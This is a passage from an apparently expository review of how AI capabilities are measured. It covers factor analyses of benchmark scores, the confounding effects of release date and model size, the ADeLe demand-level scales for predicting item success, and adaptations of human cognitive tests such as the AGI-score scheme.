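The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. A language-modelling factor could appear in HELM because it includes four language-modelling tasks, while Ilić and Gignac used none. Nine of their 12 tests came from a single multiple-choice battery, MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, and the three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with one another. They declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence partly because they tested no spatial ability. *ADELE technical blog* uses the conflict between the two studies as an example of what happens when the preconditions for factor analysis aren't met. One precondition is a set of tests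 that covers most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists spent decades assembling such a set for people, and machines may need a different one.

### Larger samples

The models in those studies were far weaker than today's, but one factor also dominates in newer samples. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70%, although up to three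 components were larger than chance would produce.

These correlations make it hard to tell what a particular benchmark measures. Two tests of the same ability should correlate more strongly than two tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that those meant to measure the same capability correlate no more strongly, on average, than those meant to measure different ones. A benchmark's "reasoning" label is therefore weak evidence that its score reflects reasoning in particular.

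Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a first component that explained about half the variance in benchmark scores, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at multi-step work on a computer but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The second component therefore seems to reflect which company made a model, much as an apparent mental ability in people might reflect which school they attended.

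*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures, using the answers that more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard gave to individual items from six benchmarks. The table gives two of its measures. Fit error is how far the correlations each structure implies are from the real ones (lower is better). Prediction is tested on answers held back from the analysis, and is the chance that the structure gives a correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a wrong one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

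| Structure | What it assumes | Fit error | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Single factor | One general ability and nothing else | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchy | A general ability that acts through one ability per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | One ability per benchmark, all related | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | A general ability plus a separate, unrelated one per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
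| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the separate abilities are related | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor structure, which did well on both measures. The hierarchical structure, the closest of the six to CHC theory, did almost as well, so these data hardly show whether the arrangement is human-like. They also assigned items to benchmarks at random, and the more flexible structures still fitted well. Much of the correlation among items therefore has little to do with which benchmark they belong to.

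### Progress over time can look like a general ability

Suppose that ten benchmarks measure ten unrelated skills. Among models released on the same day, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 5 points and are uncorrelated with scores on the others. Developers work on all ten skills, so every average rises by 10 points a year. An analyst then collects models released evenly over three years. Each average rises by 30 points in that time, which adds a variance of 30²/12 = 75 to the variance of 25 among models released on the same day. The shared 75 out of a total of 100 gives a correlation of 0.75 between every pair of benchmarks, and the first principal component accounts for about 78% of the variance. An analyst who ignored the release dates would report a stronger general factor than the one in people, even though the correlations come entirely from the rise in averages over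 time.

Epoch AI warns that the correlations it finds between benchmarks depend partly on the range of models covered. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would put models so far apart in the same order. Benchmarks that cover only a year or so of releases can more easily rank models differently.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates the capability of 757 models and finds a rank correlation of 0.88 with their release dates. It concludes that the data leave open whether capability has one dimension or several. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), adjusting every benchmark for release date lowered the first (general) factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The drop was larger, at 24.1 percentage points, when the analysis counted each base model once instead of counting every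 configuration. Shared progress over time therefore inflates the general factor considerably but does not seem to account for all of it.

### A general factor that rises and falls

Krakauer asked whether the general factor itself changes as models develop. The data covered 14 benchmarks and 39 major models, which seven organisations released between February 2019 and December 2025. Companies report only some scores for each model, so 58% of the table was empty, and most of the analysis relied on a few benchmarks with better coverage. Twenty-two models had complete scores on four of these: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The first component explained 93% of the variance in those scores. Adding GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reduced the sample to 19 models, and the first component then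 explained 90%.

To remove the effect of time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model scored above or below it. Scores rose by between 9 points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH. After this correction, all the correlations were still positive, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 93% to 81% on four benchmarks and from 90% to 77% on five. Progress on a benchmark slows as scores approach the maximum, so a straight line probably leaves some of the effect of time in those figures.

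Krakauer then divided the models into periods according to how developers were building them and analysed each period separately, using the four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

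In Krakauer's account, the factor was strongest when every laboratory was building larger models and training them on more text. It weakened as laboratories specialised, and especially after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through many steps before they answer. In the last period, a second component seemed to separate models that excel at difficult reasoning from those that excel at recall.

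The last period contains only four models, far too few to support that conclusion. Four models can differ from one another in at most three independent directions, and by chance they will vary more in one direction than in the others. Even if the four benchmarks had nothing in common, the first component would hold about 60% of the variance on average, so the figure of 64% is consistent with either a weaker general factor or none. Krakauer says the two-factor pattern in this period is only descriptive.

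Comparing the two middle periods gives better evidence. On five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. In both periods the component passed a permutation test, which estimates how large a component chance alone would produce by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times. No second component passed the test in any period or set of benchmarks that Krakauer could test.

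Krakauer argues that shared progress can't explain the fall, because scores have little time to rise within one period. But the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six, so shared progress had more time to inflate the earlier figure. The later models also scored closer to the maximum on the older benchmarks. When every model scores around 90%, the remaining differences are mostly luck, and correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before. Specialisation may explain part of the fall, but these data can't show how much.

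Krakauer also suggests that the general factor hides trade-offs, so that a gain in one skill comes with a loss in another. The correlations left after removing the first component from the five benchmarks are weak evidence for this. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24, but the arithmetic would produce nearly the same average whatever the models could do. The first component weights the benchmarks nearly equally, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero, and five such remainders with equal variances correlate at −0.25 on average. The exceptions are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated positively (0.59), as did GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), which suggests one cluster for hard reasoning and another for routine execution.

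The result also depended on the set of benchmarks. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, only nine models had complete scores and the first component fell to 62%. Across the models with scores on both, HumanEval and MMLU-Pro were almost uncorrelated (0.04).

### Size, copies and targets

Models released on the same date also differ in size, meaning the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters correlated 0.54 with the general factor. Hardy and colleagues found that size had a strong and consistent effect on the general factor, a weaker effect on the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, and almost none on the other five.

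A model's size could be a real common cause of the kind that researchers have looked for in people but not found. If so, the general factor in models would have a simple explanation, but it would mostly measure size, which a model's developer already knows. Kearns (2025) makes this objection in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. In an analysis of 19 reasoning and language tasks, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and Kearns considered it a proxy for size. Correcting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

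Kearns then built a model that treats size as a cause of ability and allows for scores flattening near the bottom and top of the scale. In this model, the dominant factor split into three, of 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns attributes the improvement to both changes, but allowing for the flattening alone gave nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The single dominant factor therefore seems to come more from using percentages correct, which are not an interval scale, than from leaving out size.

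Another difficulty is that, as Hardy and colleagues point out, many of the entries on their leaderboard are adjusted, merged or compressed versions of a small number of base models. The sample therefore contains much less independent information than its size suggests, and the base models with the most versions influence the result most. A psychologist who tested 4,000 people from a few dozen families would have the same problem.

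Even models from competing laboratories are not independent, because they learn from overlapping collections of internet text and their developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists will look at. A laboratory that trains for every benchmark in its launch announcement will raise all those scores together, even if each one needs separate work. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each because customers want them all.

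The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in coding and computer tasks did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, although this data could still improve other skills.

### Prediction without an explanation

A general factor can be useful even if nobody knows what causes it. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds that two dimensions capture most of the variation in scores across 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and uses this regularity to predict missing scores so that not every test has to be run. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) applies a similar method to 54 measures of how well models carry out tasks with tools. With half the scores hidden, it reports that one benchmark's results can predict another's to within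 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. Epoch AI relies on the same regularity when it combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. All three uses depend on benchmarks being related.

These predictions are least reliable for the models a buyer would most want to know about. The method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* can't reliably predict the scores of a model whose ability profile is unlike any other in the table. There is also no evidence yet that it works for speech, robotics or scientific simulation.

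The general factor also separates strong models from weak ones better than it ranks the strongest. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by this factor instead of by the leaderboard's average, about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

### What a fair test would need

A fairer test would compare models released within a few months of one another, so that shared progress could not produce the correlations. The models would still have to range from weak to strong, because a narrow range of ability lowers correlations, as Spearman argued it had among the students tested at Columbia University. They should also come from separate base models, which is hard to arrange. Krakauer's 39 models were the major releases of seven organisations over almost seven years, so any six-month period would include only a handful.

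The test items need to vary enough in difficulty that the best models fail some and the weakest pass some. They should also be new to the developers. Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether it correlates with the general factor, though it admits that outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual to a model without knowing its training data. Haznitrama and colleagues did roughly this with three adapted psychological tests. The average across the three correlated 0.86 with performance on standard benchmarks, but one test, a set of picture puzzles based on Raven's matrices, correlated only 0.09. They tested only ten models, so this is weak evidence at most, and the puzzles may have been hard for the models because they were pictures.

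To find out whether machine abilities have the same structure as human ones, researchers would also have to choose several tests for each proposed ability in advance, including spatial and memory tests. Otherwise, a factor may be missing only because nobody tested for it.

An experiment could avoid some of these difficulties. A developer can take two copies of one model, train one heavily on a single skill, such as programming, and see whether its scores on very different skills also rise. Age, size and earlier training could not explain a difference between the copies, because they would be the same for both. If many skills improved together, whichever one the developer trained, that would be much better evidence of a shared ability than correlations between finished products. If only the trained skill improved, a large first component across the models on the market would mostly reflect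 developers improving many skills at once.

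## Working out which abilities a task requires

Factor analysis works from scores, so it can show that two benchmarks rank models in much the same order but not which abilities either one requires. To identify those abilities, researchers have to examine the individual items, and almost every item requires more than one ability.

Suppose a model reads a two-page patient record and has to calculate how well the patient's kidneys filter blood. It must find the age, the weight and one blood result among dozens of other figures, know the right formula, convert the units and do the arithmetic. A wrong answer shows that one of these steps failed, but not which one. A right answer doesn't show that the model did every step, because it may have used a method that no person would, such as recalling the record and its answer from training text.

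Whole benchmarks have the same problem. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2026) reports scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small model trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model. The model solved 90.5% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, 59.1% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, and 61.8% of the easy half and 13.3% of the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems. People use all three benchmarks to test reasoning, so someone could cite the GSM8K score as evidence that the model reasons well, or the score on the hard half of OlymMATH as evidence that it can't.

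ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels) is a method that rates how much of each ability every test item requires, then places models on the same scales.

### Eighteen scales

An item's demand level is how much of a given ability it requires, on a fixed scale. ADeLe has 18 scales, each running from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high).

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Thinking and language | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; forming concepts and abstractions; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does and doesn't know; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
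| Knowledge | Everyday; formal sciences; natural sciences; applied sciences; social sciences and humanities |
| Extraneous | Atypicality (how unusual the item is); volume (how much work it involves) |

A 19th number, unguessability, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how hard it is to guess the answer from the format alone. A good open-ended question scores 100.

Each scale has a written rubric that describes every level and gives three sample items for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest, for example, that the Sally–Anne test requires level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. In this test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the person taking the test has to say where Sally will look.

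Carroll derived the hierarchy behind CHC theory from correlations among people's scores. ADeLe instead treats two abilities as separate if many conceivable tasks would need a lot of one and little of the other, even if the two always rise and fall together in today's people or models. Its list of abilities therefore doesn't change whenever a new generation of models arrives, but it depends on its makers' judgement.

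Zhou and colleagues define levels by how many people can solve an item, so that a level means the same on every scale. An item is at level *l* if a random group of 10ˡ people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly, but a group a tenth that size does not. Between 3% and 26% of people can therefore solve a level-2 item, and between 0.3% and 3% a level-3 item. These proportions come from statistics on how many people reach each stage of education, which Zhou and colleagues extended to the other scales as a rule of thumb. Nobody checked them by giving the items to people.

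Some ratings look wrong by that rule. The Sally–Anne test is rated level 4, so about one person in a thousand should pass it, yet most children do by the age of five. A typical GSM8K item has a quantitative demand of 2, which implies that at most a quarter of people could solve it, though it is a primary-school word problem. The levels may still put items in roughly the right order, which is enough for many predictions, but they can't support a statement such as "this model reasons as well as one person in a thousand".

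How hard a task is for people is also a poor guide to some machine failures. Counting the r's in "strawberry" would rate close to 0 on most of the scales, but the models of early 2025 struggled with it.

### Rating the items

Zhou and colleagues drew their items from 20 benchmarks in nine papers, mostly from 2024 AI conferences. They sampled up to 500 items from each of the benchmarks' 63 tasks, which gave 21,996 items. They then removed 16% of the items after GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, flagged them as ambiguous, subjective or having a wrong answer key. This filter was crude, since a researcher who checked 50 of the items with supposedly wrong keys could confirm the fault in only 32% and was unsure about 62%. Further cuts, mainly of items on which the graders, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not clearly agree, left 16,108.

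GPT-4o also rated every remaining item on all 18 scales, for a total of 289,944 ratings. A person needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale, so one person would have needed roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours to do them all.

To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 900 items, three people to an item, and settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. They used an index of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they rate at random. GPT-4o's agreement with the settled human ratings averaged 0.86, and the human raters' agreement with one another before the meeting was 0.83. Both figures are good by the usual standards, but on a six-point scale 0.86 still corresponds to a typical gap of about one level between two raters. Occasionally the gap was much larger. Zhou and colleagues report that on a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation,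 the human raters put the demand for applied science at 0 and GPT-4o put it at 4.

GPT-4o rated the items and was also the most predictable of the models tested. This doesn't seem to be because it rated as hard whatever it found hard itself, since it remained the most predictable when Zhou and colleagues replaced it as the rater with DeepSeek-V3, a model from another company. The overall quality of the predictions also barely changed. They found almost no link between the items GPT-4o got wrong and those on which its ratings differed from people's, which suggests that a model can rate problems it can't solve. But a much smaller model gave noticeably worse ratings and predictions.

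### From ratings to an ability profile

Once a model has answered the items, ADeLe draws a characteristic curve for each scale, which shows how the model's success rate falls as the demand rises. An item that is hard in some other way would distort the curve. The curve for knowledge of natural science therefore includes an item only if none of its other demands is higher. A level-3 science item that also needs level-4 logic drops out. The curve has the form

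chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*a*(*d* − *θ*)))

where *d* is the demand level, *θ* is the model's ability and *a* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *d* equals *θ*, the chance is one half. An ability of 4 therefore means that the model solves about half of the level-4 items, not most of them.

Of the 16,108 items, 3,785 qualify for the natural-science curve. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, solved 62% of them, which gives it an estimated ability of 4.3 on the curve. Zhou and colleagues point out that if a tester added 500 copies of every level-5 item, the model's accuracy would fall below 40% but its estimated ability would stay at 4.3. The other models in the study don't affect the estimate either. Item response theory, by contrast, usually estimates an item's difficulty from how a group of test-takers did on it, so its results can shift when the group changes.

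In the ability profiles of 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, larger models scored higher on the knowledge scales, and small ones scored lower even if they had learned from a stronger model. Reasoning models did better at logical and quantitative reasoning, at picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, at modelling other minds. This held even for a DeepSeek model with only seven billion parameters. If this pattern is general, the link between size and the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's sample may be due in good part to the many knowledge tests they used.

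The method does not fully separate the 18 abilities. In this set of items, the scale for forming concepts correlates above 0.8 with two other scales, including logical reasoning. An item at level 4 on both counts towards both curves, so a model that is good at logic but bad at forming concepts could get similar scores for the two. A profile may therefore understate how uneven a model's abilities are. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the curves depend on such correlations and become less accurate when few items rely mainly on one ability. Such items are rare. Eighteen scales with six levels each allow about 100 trillion combinations of demands, and existing benchmarks cover very few of them.

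The spatial reasoning scale had a more basic problem. It was the only scale on which a greater demand did not go with more failures among items for which no other demand was higher. Either the benchmarks contain too few spatial items or the scale doesn't measure what it should.

The profiles are also least reliable for the strongest models. Few items reach level 5, and if a model's curve is still above 50% there, its ability score is extrapolated. The extrapolation depends heavily on Zhou and colleagues' assumption that every model's success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20, a point that carries half of the total weight in the fit. Their strongest model, OpenAI's o1, dates from December 2024, and the ADeLe Team has since asked other researchers to help extend the scales because much more powerful models have come out. On the present scales, many of the scores for a leading model of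 late 2026 would probably depend more on this assumption than on the model's answers.

### Comparing a system with an item

Zhou and colleagues give an example in a 2025 preprint. A system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) is given an item with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). Subtracting the demands from the abilities gives (1, −2, 3, 2), so the system has more than it needs of three abilities but will probably fail because it is two levels short on the second. Raising the third ability from 4 to 5 would hardly help, but raising the second from 2 to 4 would remove the shortfall.

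The example is harder to turn into a single number because the overall chance of success depends on how the four abilities work together. With a steepness of 1, the curve gives chances of 73%, 12%, 95% and 88% for the abilities considered separately.

| Rule for combining the four | What it assumes | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply them | Each ability is a separate hurdle | 7% |
| Take the lowest | Only the weakest ability matters | 12% |
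| Geometric mean | Strengths make up for some of a weakness | 52% |
| Ordinary mean | Strengths make up for most of a weakness | 67% |

No single rule for combining abilities suits every item. Someone can recognise a friend by face or by voice, so good hearing can make up for poor eyesight, but skill in arithmetic can't make up for being unable to read the question. Zhou and colleagues tried both kinds of mean and a compromise between them, and the compromise was best at ranking items by how likely a model was to solve them. In the four-ability example, however, it still predicts a 57% chance of success. A single weakness has even less effect in a longer profile. If a system has a 90% chance on 17 abilities and a 12% chance on the last, the geometric mean is still 80%.

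The small DeepSeek model's results show that real demands don't combine in a simple way either. Its abilities were 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for forming concepts. A typical GSM8K item requires levels 2, 1 and 0 of these abilities, which fits the model's score of 90.5%. Hard OlymMATH items mostly require about level 4 and sometimes 5, so each ability's curve alone would suggest a success rate near a half, but the model solved only 13.3%. Those items also require a lot of formal knowledge and long solutions, and several demands near a model's limit seem to be much harder to meet than one. The ratings may also be too coarse to separate an ordinary level-4 problem from an olympiad one.

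The scales better explain the GPQA score. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy half of OlymMATH, but the model did slightly worse on it because GPQA requires much more knowledge of natural and applied science.

### How items mislead

If a teacher sets ten additions and marks the whole sheet wrong for a single slip, the exercise is harder even though each addition is as easy as before. Zhou and colleagues call this amalgamation, and the volume scale is meant to detect it. A pupil who gets each addition right 95% of the time will get the whole sheet right only about 60% of the time, so a tester who read that score as a measure of arithmetic would underestimate the pupil.

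Amalgamation can also look like a failure of reasoning. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues gave models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time. The models' success rate collapsed once the stacks grew beyond a certain size, which Shojaee and colleagues took as evidence that the models weren't really reasoning. Zhou and colleagues rated the puzzles and found that reasoning demands stayed at roughly 2 to 4, while most of the added difficulty came from volume.

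Simple arithmetic makes their reading plausible. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and every move follows the same rules. A solver who makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time will finish 7 discs (127 moves) 88% of the time, 10 discs (1,023 moves) 36% of the time and 12 discs (4,095 moves) only 2% of the time. However, the number of moves is extraneous only if the question is about reasoning. An employer who needs a thousand steps done without a mistake has good reason to care whether a solver stays accurate over that many.

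Multiple choice usually has the opposite effect. If a model knows the answers to 40% of the items and guesses the rest from four options, it will score 55%, and with ten options it will score 46%. Zhou and colleagues call this funnelling, because the options narrow the possible answers without changing what the problem requires. Options can also let a solver use a different method. One item in the collection gives the price of beef as 2.35 + 0.25*x* dollars after *x* weeks and the price of chicken as 1.75 + 0.40*x*, and asks for the price when the two are equal. A student who solves the equation gets *x* = 4 and a price of $3.35. A solver can also earn the mark without solving that equation, by taking each of the four prices offered, using the beef formula to find the week when beef would cost that much, and checking whether chicken costs the same that week.

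The atypicality scale is meant to deal with contamination. Common kinds of question are more likely than unusual ones to have appeared in a system's training data, so success on them is weaker evidence of ability. GPT-4o solved 98.3% of the items from the SAT, the American university admission test, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to the items' familiarity. But a rating of how familiar an item looks is only indirect evidence of contamination, because the rater can't see the training data. A strange-looking problem may have leaked onto a forum that the developer used for training, while a question that looks standard may be new.

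Sometimes a benchmark tests something other than what its name suggests. Zhou and colleagues checked 20 benchmarks against two criteria. The items should vary in how much they demand each ability the makers say the benchmark measures (a mean level of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1), and the other demands should have a mean below 2. No benchmark met both criteria. Six had no demand that varied enough. For the other 14, the researchers compared the abilities the makers named with those the items tested, and calculated what share of the abilities on either list appeared on both. The highest share was 40%, for a set of university science problems called SciBench, and nine benchmarks scored 0%.

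One of the nine benchmarks consists of medical calculations much like the kidney example. Its makers describe it as a test of medical knowledge, arithmetic and the ability to extract patient details, but the demand that varied across its items was attention, the ability to search through a long text. The questions in a civil service examination that was supposed to test logical reasoning varied mainly in how much applied and social science a candidate needed.

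These verdicts are a little harsh. The researchers chose the thresholds themselves, and a benchmark in which every item required the same high level of logic would fail the first criterion, though it would still test logic, if only by separating models near that level. The comparison between GPQA and GPQA Diamond doesn't depend on the thresholds. Many developers quote Diamond, the harder selection, as evidence of reasoning, but by ADeLe's ratings it requires more knowledge than the full set and, if anything, slightly less reasoning.

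### Predicting single answers

If the ratings capture what makes items hard, they should predict which new items a model will get right. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that averages many simple decision trees, for each model. It estimates the model's probability of success on an item from the item's 19 numbers alone.

The table uses the same kind of measure as Hardy and colleagues' comparison of factor structures, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For unseen tasks or benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues left all items from those tasks or benchmarks out of the training. The figures are averages over the 15 models.

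| What the program receives | New items from familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demands and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful of those 19 numbers | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One overall difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A model's average accuracy would score 0.5 here, because it assigns the same probability to every item. Zhou and colleagues also compared the random forest with two programs that work from the item's text, a language model they trained for the purpose and a program that uses numerical summaries of the words. On familiar tasks, the language model did about as well as the demand ratings. On unseen tasks, the ratings scored 0.81, the language model 0.79 and the word summaries 0.74. On unseen benchmarks, the scores of both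 text-based programs fell much further than those of the ratings.

The ratings also gave better-calibrated probabilities. On familiar tasks, the predicted and actual success rates differed by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with 4 for the language model and 3 for the word summaries. The gap for the ratings grew to 4 points on unseen benchmarks. Training the random forest took about four seconds on a laptop processor, while training the language model took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. Rating the items also takes computing time.

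A score of 0.75 means that, given one item the model solved and one it failed, the program identifies the solved one three times out of four. That would help a company decide which of several models should receive a question, but it would not justify relying on the answer where mistakes are dangerous. Simply asking GPT-4o to grade each item's difficulty from 1 to 5 gave 0.70 on unseen benchmarks, so the 18 scales and their long rubrics added only 0.05. The scales also give a reason for the failure, but predictive accuracy alone can't show that the reason is correct. Researchers could test it directly by rewriting an item to change one demand while leaving the others alone, then checking whether the model's success changes as its curve predicts.

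Some failures come from a tendency more than from a lack of ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A very cautious system takes the first and a reckless one takes the third, though both may be able to do the multiplication. More ability never lowers the chance of success, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. The paper therefore models the chance of success as a curve that rises and then falls as the tendency gets stronger. The curve is the product of a rising and a falling logistic curve, and it peaks between the lower and upper limits set by the item.

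The researchers pushed models from six families towards caution or risk, and did the same for three other tendencies, including answering questions beyond their knowledge. The strength of a tendency on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and abilities and tendencies together predicted success better than either alone. Because the researchers designed easy items and pushed the models on purpose, the experiments show that tendencies can be measured but not how many ordinary failures they cause.

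### How finely to divide a task

More scales would give a more detailed diagnosis, but each extra score needs its own items. Suppose a model would solve 70% of all possible items of some kind. Its score on a random sample of *n* of them has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / *n*), so halving the error takes four times as many items. The standard error is 14 percentage points with 10 items, 5 with 100 and 2 with 400.

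CHC theory lists more than 70 narrow abilities. At 400 items each, a test of 70 would need 28,000 items, well over the number in ADeLe, and three or four of the 70 scores would still be wrong by more than 4.5 points by chance. Comparing two models takes more items than scoring one. To detect a 5-point difference on a single ability, a tester needs about 670 items for each model, or somewhat fewer if both answer the same ones. Measuring a curve takes even more, because every level needs its own sample.

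ADeLe already has few items for some abilities. Its curves for knowledge of applied science are based on 7,023 items, but those for modelling other minds are based on 343, in groups of 53, 138, 139 and 13. If the true success rate were 70%, the estimate from the group of 13 would have a standard error of 13 percentage points. Adding items doesn't help if their demands repeat those of existing items. Zhou and colleagues removed 62% of the collection by thinning out items with nearly the same demands, and the models' profiles hardly changed.

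Using fewer scales may therefore be a better tradeoff. Six of the 19 numbers predicted performance on unseen benchmarks almost as well as all of them, and merging the scales into 11 broader ones worked as well as keeping them separate. But the best six depend on the models. Logical reasoning was the second most useful number for predicting the performance of Meta's models but was not in the top ten for DeepSeek's. A tester who kept only the scales that mattered for one generation of models could miss abilities that limit the next.

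Another way to divide tasks is to start from jobs. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, sorts work into 41 general activities, a few hundred intermediate ones and about 2,000 detailed ones. ESCO, the European Commission's equivalent, lists nearly 14,000 skills, such as using spreadsheet software. At 400 items per skill, testing a model on all of ESCO would take more than five million items. But a general O*NET activity such as "getting information" covers both looking up a bus timetable and interviewing a reluctant witness, so a single score for it would mean little.

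Job lists have the advantage over lists of abilities that they include only work someone pays for, but they do not show how hard that work is or which abilities it requires. Zhou and colleagues compared ADeLe with a list of six common uses of AI, including summarising, technical help and reviewing work. Given only an item's ratings on those six uses, the random forest scored 0.56 on unseen benchmarks, little better than guessing. Adding one overall difficulty rating raised the score to 0.71.

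Rating the abilities that each activity requires would combine the two approaches. O*NET already does this for whole occupations, rating the level of 52 abilities, such as deductive reasoning and manual dexterity, that each one requires. ADeLe's scales grew out of a 2021 study by Tolan and colleagues, who described tasks from worker surveys, occupational databases and AI benchmarks using the same list of 14 abilities. They recorded only whether a task needed each ability, not how much. An average for an occupation is much coarser than a rating for an item. An accountant spends some hours copying figures and others deciding whether a company is hiding a loss, so a single reasoning level would not describe either task well.

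## Giving human cognitive tests to machines

ADeLe's makers wrote their own rubrics. A quicker option is to give machines the tests that psychologists have refined over decades, which already have scores from thousands of people for comparison. Researchers led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and a team at Google DeepMind have each used this idea to build a scheme for measuring AGI. They chose different lists of abilities, so the same machine could look closer to AGI under one scheme than under the other.

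### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, a defender of CHC theory, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of it. They adapted ten broad abilities from CHC theory and made each worth 10% of a total "AGI score", though they concede that other weights could be reasonable. The table gives their scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

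| Ability (10% each) | The kind of item that tests it | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability about dice | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the flights available | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
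| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that can't fold into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Do simple sums quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

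Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task, give a few examples and leave a person to test and score the system, rather than supplying a fixed set of items. They do this because a system can solve every item in a dataset without being able to do the task the dataset represents. A human grader can vary the questions and use the best tests available at the time, so the definition shouldn't go out of date as quickly as a benchmark.

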